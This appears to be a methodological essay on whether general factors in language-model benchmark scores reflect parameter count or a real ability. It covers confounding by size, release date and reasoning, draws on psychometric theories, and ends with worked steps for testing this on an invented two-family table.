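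Size is also less informative than it used to be, even when a developer publishes it. Many recent models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used to process each token, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. Models can now also score higher by reasoning at length before they answer, with no increase in parameters.

### How well published sizes still predict scores

Dai and Fan give a model a string of identical items, such as repeated "a"s separated by commas, and ask how many there are. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gets the exact number more often than not. The median capacity is 50 items and the maximum is 627. Across the 103 models with public sizes, the rank correlation between counting capacity and total parameter count is 0.69.

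That correlation is about as high as those for Burnell's comprehension factor (0.70) and Ilić and Gignac's general factor (0.62), even though a single test should correlate with size less strongly than a factor. So size is clearly still related to performance, at least for counting.

The correlation with size may be unusually strong for counting, though. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across release years, and turning reasoning on made no difference to the median in 77 models that Dai and Fan tested both ways. On a benchmark where newer models and reasoning models do much better, release date and reasoning would probably weaken the correlation with size.

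Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on short stories about false beliefs. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. The model then completes a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is. A regression on log size, log training tokens and instruction tuning explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. Log size was the only significant predictor, and a tenfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points to accuracy.

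The best model, however, was OLMo 2 13B, at 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. It beat the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 73.4% in a supplementary test. This doesn't contradict the trend, because the regression predicts a gain of only 8 × log₁₀(32/13), or about 3 points, between 13 and 32 billion parameters, and other differences between models can easily outweigh that.

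The result for training tokens is harder to interpret because, as in Cai and colleagues' data, the estimate relies mainly on comparisons between families, and here there are only five. These families, which include Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are also fairly old. Trott and colleagues chose open models so they could verify properties like size, but this meant leaving out the most capable models.

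### Two parameter counts for one model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3 235B A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. The total limits how much the model can store. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, so estimates of training compute should use that count.

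Counting active rather than total parameters can change which of two models is larger. In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), 17 models answered 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, and experts graded the answers. Gemma 4 31B outscored Qwen3 235B A22B. Gemma has less than a seventh as many total parameters as Qwen3 but more active ones, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

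Dai and Fan compared the two counts as predictors of counting capacity in 53 models for which they had both.

| Measure of size | Rank correlation with counting capacity | With the other count held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Active parameters | 0.16 | −0.39 |

We calculate from these figures that the active and total counts correlate at only about 0.6. Correcting for the total count would remove 42% of the variance in the ranks, but an analyst who corrected for the active count would remove less than 3% and might decide that size was irrelevant.

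Dai and Fan conclude that counting depends on a model's total parameters, not the number it uses per token. Among the 29 mixture-of-experts models, those with a smaller share of active parameters tended to have higher capacities, with a correlation of −0.72. But if developers have been moving towards models with more experts and a smaller active share, that share also indicates how new a model is. Other tests might depend more on the number of active parameters, so an analyst should try both counts.

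### Leaving out the models of unknown size

Analysing only the models with published sizes is the simplest approach when some are missing, but it often excludes the best models. In Foster and colleagues' study, the three proprietary models, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the top three scores, at 72%, 64% and 60%.

Foster and colleagues first assigned estimated sizes to these three models and found a correlation of 0.56 between parameter count and average score. When they removed the three models, no correlation between size and any measure of answer quality was statistically significant among the remaining 14.

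That is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With 14 models, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. The rank correlation across all 17 models was 0.68. If the three proprietary models also had the three largest assigned sizes, the rank correlation among the other 14 must still have been about 0.4 (our calculation).

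The 14 also include two base models, which can barely do the task. One of them, DeepSeek V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters but scored 2.7%. This lowers the correlation between size and score, though the low score has little to do with the model's size.

Foster and colleagues emphasize the number of partly correct answers, which had no significant correlation with size, whether or not the proprietary models were included. They take this to support their view that post-training (the training after the base model is complete) adds linguistic skills piecemeal. But the number of partly correct answers is a poor measure of ability because it can stay the same as a model improves, if some wrong answers become partly correct while some partly correct answers become fully correct.

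Dai and Fan also tested how well models keep track of four objects while pairs of them swap places. With reasoning off, tracking and counting capacity had a rank correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. Only 11 of these models had public sizes, and among those 11, the partial correlation with size held constant was 0.01. Size seems to explain the entire relationship.

Much of the drop from 0.66 to 0.01 happened when the proprietary models were excluded, before any correction for size. Among the remaining 11 models, size correlated with tracking capacity at only 0.38. By the partial correlation formula, correcting for size could then give 0.01 only if tracking and counting correlated at no more than about 0.38 in those models. With 11 models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, and Dai and Fan say the sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

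### Guessing the missing sizes

Keeping the proprietary models in the analysis requires guessing their sizes, and those guesses can create a correlation between size and score. Suppose the two are uncorrelated among 14 models of known size, and we add three models that score two standard deviations above the average of the 14 and assign all three the same size. The size we assign then determines whether the correlation across all 17 models is positive, negative or zero.

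| Assigned size, relative to the other 14 | Correlation between size and score across all 17 |
|---|---|
| Average | 0 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 0.25 |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 0.41 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 0.50 |

Wrong sizes also spoil a correction for size, in a direction that depends on the kind of mistake. In World A, where the tests share only size, the partial correlation between two tests should be zero. But if the recorded sizes contain random errors and correlate at 0.71 with the true ones, each test correlates with recorded size at 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.50. The partial correlation is then

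(0.49 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.32

The analyst would report a general ability beyond size, and it would be nothing but size that the correction had missed.

Guesses based on performance cause the opposite error, because controlling for them can remove most of the correlation that a real ability produces between tests. Suppose the tests share an ability unrelated to size, and each correlates with it at 0.7. If an analyst assumes that better models are bigger, the guesses might correlate with the ability at 0.9. Each test then correlates with guessed size at 0.63, and controlling for guessed size lowers the correlation between tests from 0.49 to 0.15.

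Price is an imperfect substitute for size, although large models cost more to run. Dai and Fan found a rank correlation of 0.60 between counting capacity and the price of a model's output. They describe price as the market's estimate of a model's usefulness, confounded with size. Correcting for price would therefore remove some differences in ability along with differences in size, as does correcting for a size guessed from performance.

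### Reasoning raises scores at a fixed size

DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 have the same number of parameters, but R1 had extra training in reasoning. On LALA, V3 scored 40.5% and R1 scored 49.1%. But the reasoning version of a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model scored lower (29.7%) than the ordinary instruction-tuned version (34.9%).

The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. When Dai and Fan turned reasoning on in 13 models, tracking capacity rose in 12 of them, and the median change across all 13 was a factor of 4.6. Counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Many of the tracking results with reasoning on are uncertain, often because models reached the output limit. Dai and Fan suggest that a model can write down where each object is after each swap, but can't link a written count to one particular item in a row of identical ones. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation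 of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, four models did better on text versions of multiple-choice pattern puzzles when reasoning was turned off.

Reasoning increases the scale of the computation a model uses to answer, which neither parameter counts nor training compute measures. In the counting test, models wrote a median of 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so writing 224 times as many tokens takes about as much arithmetic as answering without reasoning would take a model with 224 times the active parameters.

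If reasoning helps on most benchmarks, it can create a general factor among models of equal size. For example, if half the models in a table are reasoning models, and they average two within-group standard deviations above the rest on every test, any two tests will correlate at 0.5 even if their scores are uncorrelated within each group. Controlling for parameter count won't change this if both groups have the same mix of sizes.

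### A strong factor with several possible causes

This possibility matters for *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, whose factor analysis of 156 models found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. The ten benchmarks include competition mathematics, graduate-level science, several kinds of programming, and agentic tasks. GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, had the highest loading, 0.94. The paper reports no check for model size, release date or reasoning training.

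None of these three is likely to have produced the factor alone. If size were all the benchmarks shared, it would have to correlate with GPQA Diamond at 0.94, but the closest relationship with size among Kearns's 19 tasks was equivalent to a correlation of 0.72. The loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks. For reasoning training alone to produce that, the two halves in the example above would have to differ by about 3.5 standard deviations.

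Together, though, size, recency and reasoning could account for much of the factor, because a large, new reasoning model has all three advantages on every benchmark in the table. The data come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. One could at least add release dates and reasoning settings to such a table, even where parameter counts are unavailable.

### When release date takes the place of size

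Because training improves over time, release date can act as a common cause in the same way as data quality in World B. It can also hide the effect of size. In World D, let d be the release date, and suppose that newer models are on average somewhat smaller, so that s and d correlate at −0.4. Both help equally on every test:

x_i = 0.6s + 0.6d + 0.75e_i

Each test's correlation with size is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, so size appears to explain only 13% of the variance. Among models released at the same time, the correlation would be 0.59. Two tests correlate at 0.43, and controlling for size only reduces this to 0.35. An analyst would conclude that most of the general factor was unrelated to scale and was probably an ability. Controlling for both size and date would reduce the partial correlation to zero.

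Dai and Fan found that models from before the public release of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, scored poorly on it whatever their counting capacity. Twenty-nine later models from eight developers scored higher, and their scores rose with counting capacity. The later models may have become familiar with the puzzle format, but Dai and Fan caution that comparing models by date can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of everything else that changed.

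Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude Opus models, so outsiders can't tell whether more parameters contributed to the models' progress on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. This time horizon rose from 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, while counting capacity hardly changed, from 627 to 622.

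Training compute would also account for the amount of training text, but closed developers rarely disclose the numbers needed to calculate it. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering.

### Holding a general index constant

Dai and Fan tried another substitute, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. They used it to check the three benchmarks that correlated most strongly with counting capacity.

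| Benchmark | Rank correlation with counting capacity (models) | With the index held constant (models) |
|---|---|---|
| Balrog | 0.87 (16) | 0.07 (13) |
| WeirdML | 0.80 (49) | 0.30 (43) |
| METR time horizon | 0.78 (27) | 0.74 (24) |

The links with Balrog and WeirdML mostly disappear after controlling for an index of benchmark scores, and Dai and Fan attribute them to general capability. But the index rises with anything that raises benchmark scores, including size, newer training methods and reasoning. Controlling for it removes the effects of all of these together, so the result can't show whether size or ability explains the original correlations.

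The link with METR's time horizon remains, and it is still significant after correcting for the 66 benchmarks screened. Counting and long tasks therefore seem to share something that the index doesn't capture. Dai and Fan suggest that both require a model to keep a running summary of everything that has happened so far. Size could also explain the link, since it correlates with counting capacity at 0.69, but Dai and Fan could not test this because most of the models with a METR score are proprietary and their parameter counts weren't available.

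## Is size a confounder or a cause of ability?

The comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlates with log size at 0.70, and the dominant factor in Kearns's analysis at about 0.69. Burnell and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at comprehension, while Kearns concluded that his factor was a proxy for parameter count and called it "illusory". The correlations are nearly equal, so the researchers disagree about how to interpret a correlation with size.

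| Study | Models and tests | Main factor's share of variance | Main factor's relation to size | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | 0.70 with log size | Larger models comprehend better |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | 0.54 with size, 0.62 by rank | Larger models have more general ability |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% | Almost linear in log compute within a family | General capability |
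| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72% of common variance | About 0.69 with log size | A proxy for size |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | – | Rises by 1.05 for a tenfold increase in size | A real ability that size improves |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Not tested | A general factor with specialised skills beneath it |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not tested | General capability |

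In all seven studies, the researchers compared existing models. None of them changed a model's size to see how its scores changed, so the results are compatible with several accounts of how size relates to ability.

### Three causal pictures

Size might improve many separate skills. A larger model has room for more French vocabulary and more chemistry, but knowing one doesn't help with the other. Scores on French and chemistry tests will still correlate across models, and size will confound that correlation, as in World A.

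Size might instead improve one general ability, which then raises every score. In that case the general factor measures a real ability through which size affects the scores.

Size might have no effect on scores by itself. A developer that can afford to train a very large model can also afford better data and more experiments, and these may raise the scores instead.

| | Separate skills | General ability | Better training |
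|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, with size held constant | No correlation | A correlation, unless size completely determines the ability | A correlation that disappears once training quality is also constant |
| Models of equal size | No general factor | A general factor, if anything besides size affects the ability | A general factor that follows training quality |
| Same training, more parameters | Every score rises, each at its own rate | Scores rise in proportion to their loadings | Scores don't change |

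Training experiments show that size affects performance. Ilić and Gignac cite one in which Google varied the parameter count of PaLM 2 from 3.86 to 16.1 billion and ran 27 tests. Performance rose with size, though not linearly on every test. The pattern is similar in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Better training could still explain part of the correlation between size and ability across developers, as token counts do in World C. But in the regression by Trott and colleagues, size predicted accuracy even with token count and instruction tuning included.

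Separate skills that have only model size in common also can't explain the correlations between tests. After Kearns removed each task's trend with size, the tasks still correlated at 0.48 on average. The skills could still be separate if size, data quality and tuning each improve many of them independently.

Distinguishing that version from a general ability requires changing two things about a model and comparing the results. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a general ability. If extra parameters and better data both work only through that ability, each should raise the three scores in the ratio 4:3:2. If better data helps most on the test with the lowest loading, at least one of the two changes affects scores other than through the general ability.

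Cai and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, finding that mathematics depends more on training tokens and HellaSwag more on model size. If tokens and size both acted through a single ability, the ratio of their effects would be the same for every skill. The finding is only weak evidence against a single ability, because their estimate of the effect of tokens may include other improvements in newer models.

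### Why remove size?

Suppose a factor correlates with log size at 0.99, and an analyst names it "comprehension". Anyone with a list of parameter counts could have ranked the models almost the same way. The name adds a claim about reading that the factor doesn't support. The developer also chooses the parameter count before the model has learned anything.

Somebody choosing between two 8-billion-parameter models learns nothing from a factor that only measures size. If a developer releases a larger model trained with a new method, a higher factor score doesn't show that the method worked.

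Kearns objects to factor analyses on these grounds, but the abilities in his own structured model still include the part that size predicts. His position is therefore closer to Ilić and Gignac's than his criticism of their general factor suggests.

### What the correction throws away

If we corrected French exam results for the number of years each student had studied French, the corrected scores would show who learned unusually fast rather than who speaks French well. This is because years of study improve the exam result by improving the student's French.

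Removing size from a model's score can have the same effect. In the single-ability reading of World B, ability is 0.81s + 0.58u, where s is log size and u is data quality. Suppose a large model has s = 2 and u = −0.5, and a small one has s = −1 and u = 1. Their abilities are 1.33 and −0.23, so the large model should score about 1.3 standard deviations higher on every test. Removing size discards 66% of the variance in ability and leaves only 0.58u, which ranks the small model higher, at 0.58 compared with −0.29 for the large one.

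Hardy and colleagues think that something like this structure holds on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of their benchmark-specific factors hardly change with size, so they suggest that when scores on one benchmark appear to rise with size, the effect may come mainly through the general factor. If they are right, an analyst who adjusts those scores for size removes mostly general ability.

The over-correction argument, however, doesn't require that a general ability exist. Even if size improves French and chemistry separately, the larger model knows more French, and adjusting its French score for size would hide some of that knowledge.

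Size can be a cause of ability in both French and chemistry and also confound the correlation between them. Much of the dispute comes from treating "confounder" as a property of size itself, when a variable confounds a relationship between two other variables. Researchers should hold size constant when they ask whether the two skills are related, but not when they ask how good a model is at French. A French score corrected for size measures how much skill a developer gets out of a given number of parameters.

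The same distinction applies to release date. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from the scores on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. This shows that the benchmarks share more than a tendency for newer models to do better. But the corrected scores measure only how good a model was for its time. Unlike size, release date can't cause ability, since it only stands in for whatever developers changed in the meantime.

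### What a correlation well below 1 implies

If a factor were identical to size, its scores would follow log size almost perfectly, apart from measurement error. Ilić and Gignac estimate that their general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a total score on their tests. If that factor were identical to size, the total score would correlate with size at √0.94, or about 0.97. The observed rank correlation between the factor scores and size was 0.62. For errors in the recorded sizes to explain the gap, recorded and true sizes would have to correlate at only about 0.64, which is hard to believe for open models.

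A correlation of 0.62 shows that the factor is not only size, so something else makes some models better than others across these tests. It may be an ability, but it could also be leaked test questions or damage from careless fine-tuning. We can't tell from the correlation whether size acts on one ability or on many separate skills.

A correlation close to 1 would be just as ambiguous. If every developer used the same data and methods, size could completely determine ability and so correlate perfectly with it. The ability would still be real, just as a student's knowledge of French is real even if years of study predict it exactly.

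*AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between creativity scores and total parameter count among 42 open-weight models. Creativity scores also correlate at 0.77 with Artificial Analysis's index of general performance, in a set that includes proprietary models of undisclosed size. If creativity and the index shared only size, they could correlate at no more than 0.69, even if the index followed size perfectly. Something else probably connects them, although the comparison is loose because the two correlations cover different sets of models.

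### Correlated tests without a general ability

Psychologists have argued about the positive manifold for over a century, and several of their theories explain it without a general ability. They disagree partly about the direction of cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a "reflective" general factor, which causes test performance, from a "formative" one, which is a consequence of it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, whereas an economic index summarises what companies have done without causing it.

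Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind contains many small elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond has the same chance of being sampled. Suppose the bonds are independent and equally important, and each test uses a random fraction p of them. Any two tests then have a fraction p of their bonds in common, so they correlate at p. If each test used 73% of the bonds, the average correlation would be 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data.

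A language model's bonds might be the facts and procedures it picked up in training. Larger models could then score higher because they have more bonds. This would fit the finding in *AGC-Bench* that the total parameter count, which limits how much a model can store, predicts creativity better than the active count does (0.69 against 0.37). But in Thomson's theory, as van der Maas and colleagues explain it, people's test scores would stop correlating if psychologists could design tests with no bonds in common. Language models' scores on such tests would still correlate, because size affects how many bonds of every kind a model has.

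Van der Maas and colleagues favour a different theory, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, for example, and reasoning helps with new words. Each ability x_i changes over time as

dx_i/dt = a_i·x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ M_ij·x_i·x_j/K_i

where a_i is a growth rate, K_i is the limit the ability would reach on its own, and M_ij is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when

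x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij·x_j

If two abilities have unrelated, equally variable limits and M = 0.3 in both directions, they end up correlating at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.55, though no general ability exists at the start. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so factor analysis can't distinguish the two.

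Researchers can repeat a model's training with changes, which they cannot do with a child's development. If mutualism holds, extra training in one skill should improve others. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on instruction following, mathematics scores rose little or not at all. This is weak evidence against mutualism, because the theory requires only weak links between abilities. It also concerns how abilities develop together, and these models had already finished pretraining.

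Process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's view. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) explain that tests draw on specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and on more general ones, most of which are executive (they control attention and behaviour). Scores correlate because these general processes overlap across tests. In this theory there is "no such thing as general cognitive ability". Andrew Conway, one of the theory's originators, also co-authored Burnell's study, which may be why Burnell and colleagues attribute correlations between abilities to complex tasks that need several of them. For language models, keeping to an answer format could be such an overlapping process, since a model that fails at it loses marks on almost every test.

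Krakauer applies these ideas to language models. He distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. He asks whether benchmarks correlate because of a shared mechanism or only because models learn from overlapping text. To help answer this, he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden.

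Most of that pattern comes from arithmetic. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores after removing it must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of −1/4, whatever they measure. The positive correlations are more informative. With the first component removed, MATH correlates with GPQA at 0.59 and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests at least two distinct groups of skills, though the sample is only 19 models.

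Size still has an effect under all of these theories, but they change what it could be acting on. If the general factor is only an index, size has to work through the bonds, processes or separate abilities that the index summarises, rather than through the index itself. In the same way, a tax cut moves a stock index by affecting the companies in it.

### Is parameter count like brain size?

The early factor analyses by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac both compare model size to properties of the brain. The comparison holds in one respect, because in both models and brains the number of parts predicts test scores, but the organisation of those parts also matters. It also gives some support to the over-correction argument, since few people would say that psychologists should adjust IQ scores for brain volume.

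But brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variance in IQ, while the rank correlation of 0.62 corresponds to about 38%. A factor analysis of human test scores is therefore unlikely to yield a factor that mostly reflects brain volume. The models in Burnell's sample also vary in size far more than the brains of healthy adults do.

The comparison with brain size is weakest on causes. A developer can train the same kind of model at four sizes, as Google did with PaLM 2, but nobody can raise the same person again with a larger brain. Developers also tend to train larger models on more text, whereas people with larger brains aren't deliberately given more schooling.

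Comparing models from different developers is perhaps more like comparing species, which differ greatly in brain size and in much else. Ilić and Gignac compare species in their primate example, but the general factors they cite in orangutans and dogs describe differences between animals of the same species. Evidence that brain size matters in one kind of comparison doesn't automatically apply to the other.

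### A factor describes a sample, not one model

Van der Maas and colleagues warn that one general factor in test scores doesn't imply one general intelligence module in the brain. They give the example of chess, where the amount of training may explain why some people play better than others but explains almost nothing about how anyone plays.

Parameter count helps predict which of two models will score higher, but it doesn't explain how either model solves a problem. A factor analysis can also miss an essential ability if models don't differ in it. For example, if all models could read English equally well, reading English would contribute nothing to any factor, though no model could pass the tests without it.

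A general factor can also change when the models themselves do not. In World A, the factor disappears if the sample includes only models of one size, although those models give the same answers as before. Krakauer's results show a similar change in real data. On the same four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. These samples are tiny, so the exact shares mean little. If the decline is real, it means that the newer models differed from each other in more ways, not that GPT-4 became less general in late 2024.

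"Size improves the general factor" therefore describes differences between models. A claim that a particular model has a general ability would need evidence about how that model works.

### What a claim about ability needs beyond correlations

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On the causal account, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, the ability must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. The idea that size raises one general ability is a causal claim of this kind. Freiesleben considers such claims hard to defend for language models. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but nothing comparable for reasoning.

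On the inferential account, people must justify how they use a score. An employer who wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that the score predicts success at that task, but doesn't have to care whether the score comes from size. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 and which defines an ability by its place in a network of expected relationships. Before building a benchmark, researchers write down which tasks make up reasoning, which abilities should correlate with it and which should not. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence. The researchers then compare these expectations with the scores of many models. If the scores don't match the expectations, either the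 benchmark or the theory could be at fault, and he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, because people who read that a language model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to carry over whole systems from cognitive science, because human performance doesn't follow scaling laws. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and failed, which gives Kearns some support, but Freiesleben also expects that the network for language models may turn out different.

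Freiesleben treats the general factor as a constraint that abilities should correlate in systematic ways, not as a real entity. Borsboom replies to this kind of argument that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't establish a cause, but argues that a real causal structure would produce them, so getting them wrong counts against a theory.

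Parameter count makes this check too easy to pass. Size alone can make every pair of tests correlate positively, so a network that predicts only positive correlations will fit whether or not the abilities in it exist. If the network instead predicts that some abilities are unrelated, size can make them correlate anyway, and the theory will look wrong. The network therefore needs predictions about models of equal size. For example, the correlation between Burnell's comprehension and reasoning factors seems to fit the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but about half of it disappears when size is held constant, and the rest could be due to chance.

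## How to test whether a factor is a proxy for size

The eight steps below rule out different explanations for a factor, because no single calculation can show whether it reflects anything besides parameter count. The steps require a table of scores and each model's parameter count, family and base model.

This invented table shows scores for two model families, Alder and Birch. An analyst extracts a factor from the reading, arithmetic and coding scores, and holds out the trivia scores for step 6.

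| Model | Parameters (billions) | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding | Factor score | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 40% | 18% | 32% | 30.0 | 26% |
| Alder | 3.2 | 38% | 40% | 31% | 36.3 | 48% |
| Alder | 10 | 48% | 50% | 57% | 51.7 | 40% |
| Alder | 32 | 70% | 48% | 56% | 58.0 | 62% |
| Birch | 1 | 52% | 42% | 38% | 44.0 | 38% |
| Birch | 3.2 | 50% | 40% | 59% | 49.7 | 60% |
| Birch | 10 | 60% | 50% | 53% | 54.3 | 52% |
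| Birch | 32 | 82% | 72% | 74% | 76.0 | 74% |

The first three tests correlate with each other at about 0.82, and the first principal component explains 88% of their variance. This component weights the tests almost equally, so a plain average can serve as the factor score.

### Step 1: plot the factor against log size

One test is to plot the factor scores against log size, fit a curve and report its R². Here a straight line fits well enough. The factor rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.72.

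Whether 0.72 is high depends on the tests. If k tests shared nothing but size, and size explained a share q of the variance in each, their average would have an R² of

kq / (1 + (k − 1)q)

In the table, q is 0.63 and k is 3, which gives 0.84. An R² close to that value would suggest that the factor is a proxy for size. The observed R² is lower, at 0.72, which suggests that the tests share something besides size. Even a perfect fit would not rule out a real ability, since size could completely determine that ability.

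R² also depends on the range of sizes. Among the four models with 3.2 or 10 billion parameters, the slope is still 20 points but R² drops to 0.52. An analyst with only those models might wrongly conclude that size matters less.

The factor scores must come from the test scores alone, because factor scores from a statistical model that includes size, such as Hardy and colleagues' regression, already partly depend on size.

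### Step 2: remove size from each test and repeat the analysis

To test whether a factor is a proxy for size, researchers can fit a curve to each test's scores against log size, subtract it, and rerun the factor analysis on the residuals. For example, the curve for reading predicts a score of 40% for a 1-billion-parameter model. The smallest Alder and Birch models, both that size, scored 40% and 52%, so their residuals are 0 and 12 percentage points.

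If the tests shared only size, the residuals would be roughly uncorrelated, and the first component would explain about 33% of their variance. In the table, the residuals still correlate at 0.50, and the first component explains 67%. But with only eight models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.41 to 0.91.

Adjusting for size with the wrong curve can leave correlations, as in the earlier example with S-shaped scores. Biologists face the same problem when they remove the effect of body size from measurements of shape. *Size, shape, and form* recommends residuals from a regression on size. These are always uncorrelated with size, but their expected value is the same at every size only if the true relation is linear, so a zero correlation is no evidence that the curve was right. The analyst should plot the residuals against size and, if they form an arch,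 try an S-shaped curve with a floor at the guessing rate. With few models, though, a very flexible curve can also remove differences that have nothing to do with size.

### Step 3: compare models of similar size, then models of one family

When models are compared within a narrow band of sizes, the curve relating size to score hardly matters. If scores rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in size, the expected difference between models with 7 and 9 billion parameters is only about 2 points. If a general factor appears across all sizes but disappears within every band, size probably produced it. If the factor still appears within bands, it could be because some developers have better training methods.

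Subtracting each family's average from the residuals of step 2 checks this. Averaged over the four sizes, Birch models score 12 points higher than Alder models on each of the three tests. After the subtraction, the correlations between the tests fall from 0.50 to exactly zero. So the factor contains something besides size, but only a difference between two families. Birch may have more general ability, better training data or leaked test questions.

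This calculation assumes that size has the same effect in every family. *The differentiated impacts and constraints of allometry, phylogeny, and environment*, a study of ankle bones in ruminants, found that two main branches of ruminants followed different trends with size, so it applied a similar correction only within one of them. Language model families can differ in the same way, for instance if one developer trains larger models on more text and another doesn't. The analyst should compare the slopes before pooling families.

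### Size and family in a study of multilingual models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) checked for both size and family as confounds. It compared four measures of how much a model's internal representations overlap between languages. For each measure, it tested whether models with more overlap are better at transfer, which means learning a task in English and then doing it in other languages. The study covered 21 base models from five families, with 0.125 to 14 billion parameters, on five tasks.

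They first calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the transfer scores, then the partial correlation controlling for log size. For the family check, they shuffled the transfer scores within each model family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with transfer | With log size held constant | p-value from shuffling within families |
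|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Whether nearby points come from different languages | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | Whether single neurons respond alike | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | Whether words fit another language's cluster better | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | Overall geometry | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The result for ANC shows why a size check isn't enough. ANC's correlation with transfer is unchanged when size is held constant, but the correlation does not clearly appear within model families. Holmström and colleagues conclude that it depends on differences between families, and that only ILO passes all their checks.

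The evidence for ILO is incomplete because these checks hold size and family constant only one at a time. Any two of the first three tests in the invented table would also pass both checks, since they correlate at 0.50 with size held constant and at 0.78 within families, where size still varies. But their correlation is zero when size and family are both held constant. ILO could pass for the same reason, because larger models in most of the families have both more overlap and better transfer. A stricter test would remove size from both variables and then shuffle the residuals within families.

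The shuffling test would also have little power with so few models. Holmström and colleagues say that the effective sample for comparisons between families is closer to five than to 21. The SmolLM3 family has only one size, so it contributes nothing to the shuffling. A high p-value in such a small sample doesn't show that there is no relationship.

### Step 4: count near-copies once

An analyst should keep one model per base model, or weight each entry by one divided by the number of entries with the same base. If the analyst chooses which model to keep at random, they should repeat the analysis with different choices. To compute confidence intervals, they should resample whole groups of related models instead of single entries.

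Near-copies of a model can raise or lower the apparent effect of size without adding new evidence about it. If we add 20 fine-tunes of the largest Birch model with the same scores as the original, the R² from step 1 rises from 0.72 to 0.87. If we instead add 20 copies of the smallest Birch model, the R² falls to 0.63.

A link with size that remains after copies are removed is more credible. A general factor that disappears probably came from a few popular base models. The remaining models are still not independent, because base models from one developer often share data and methods.

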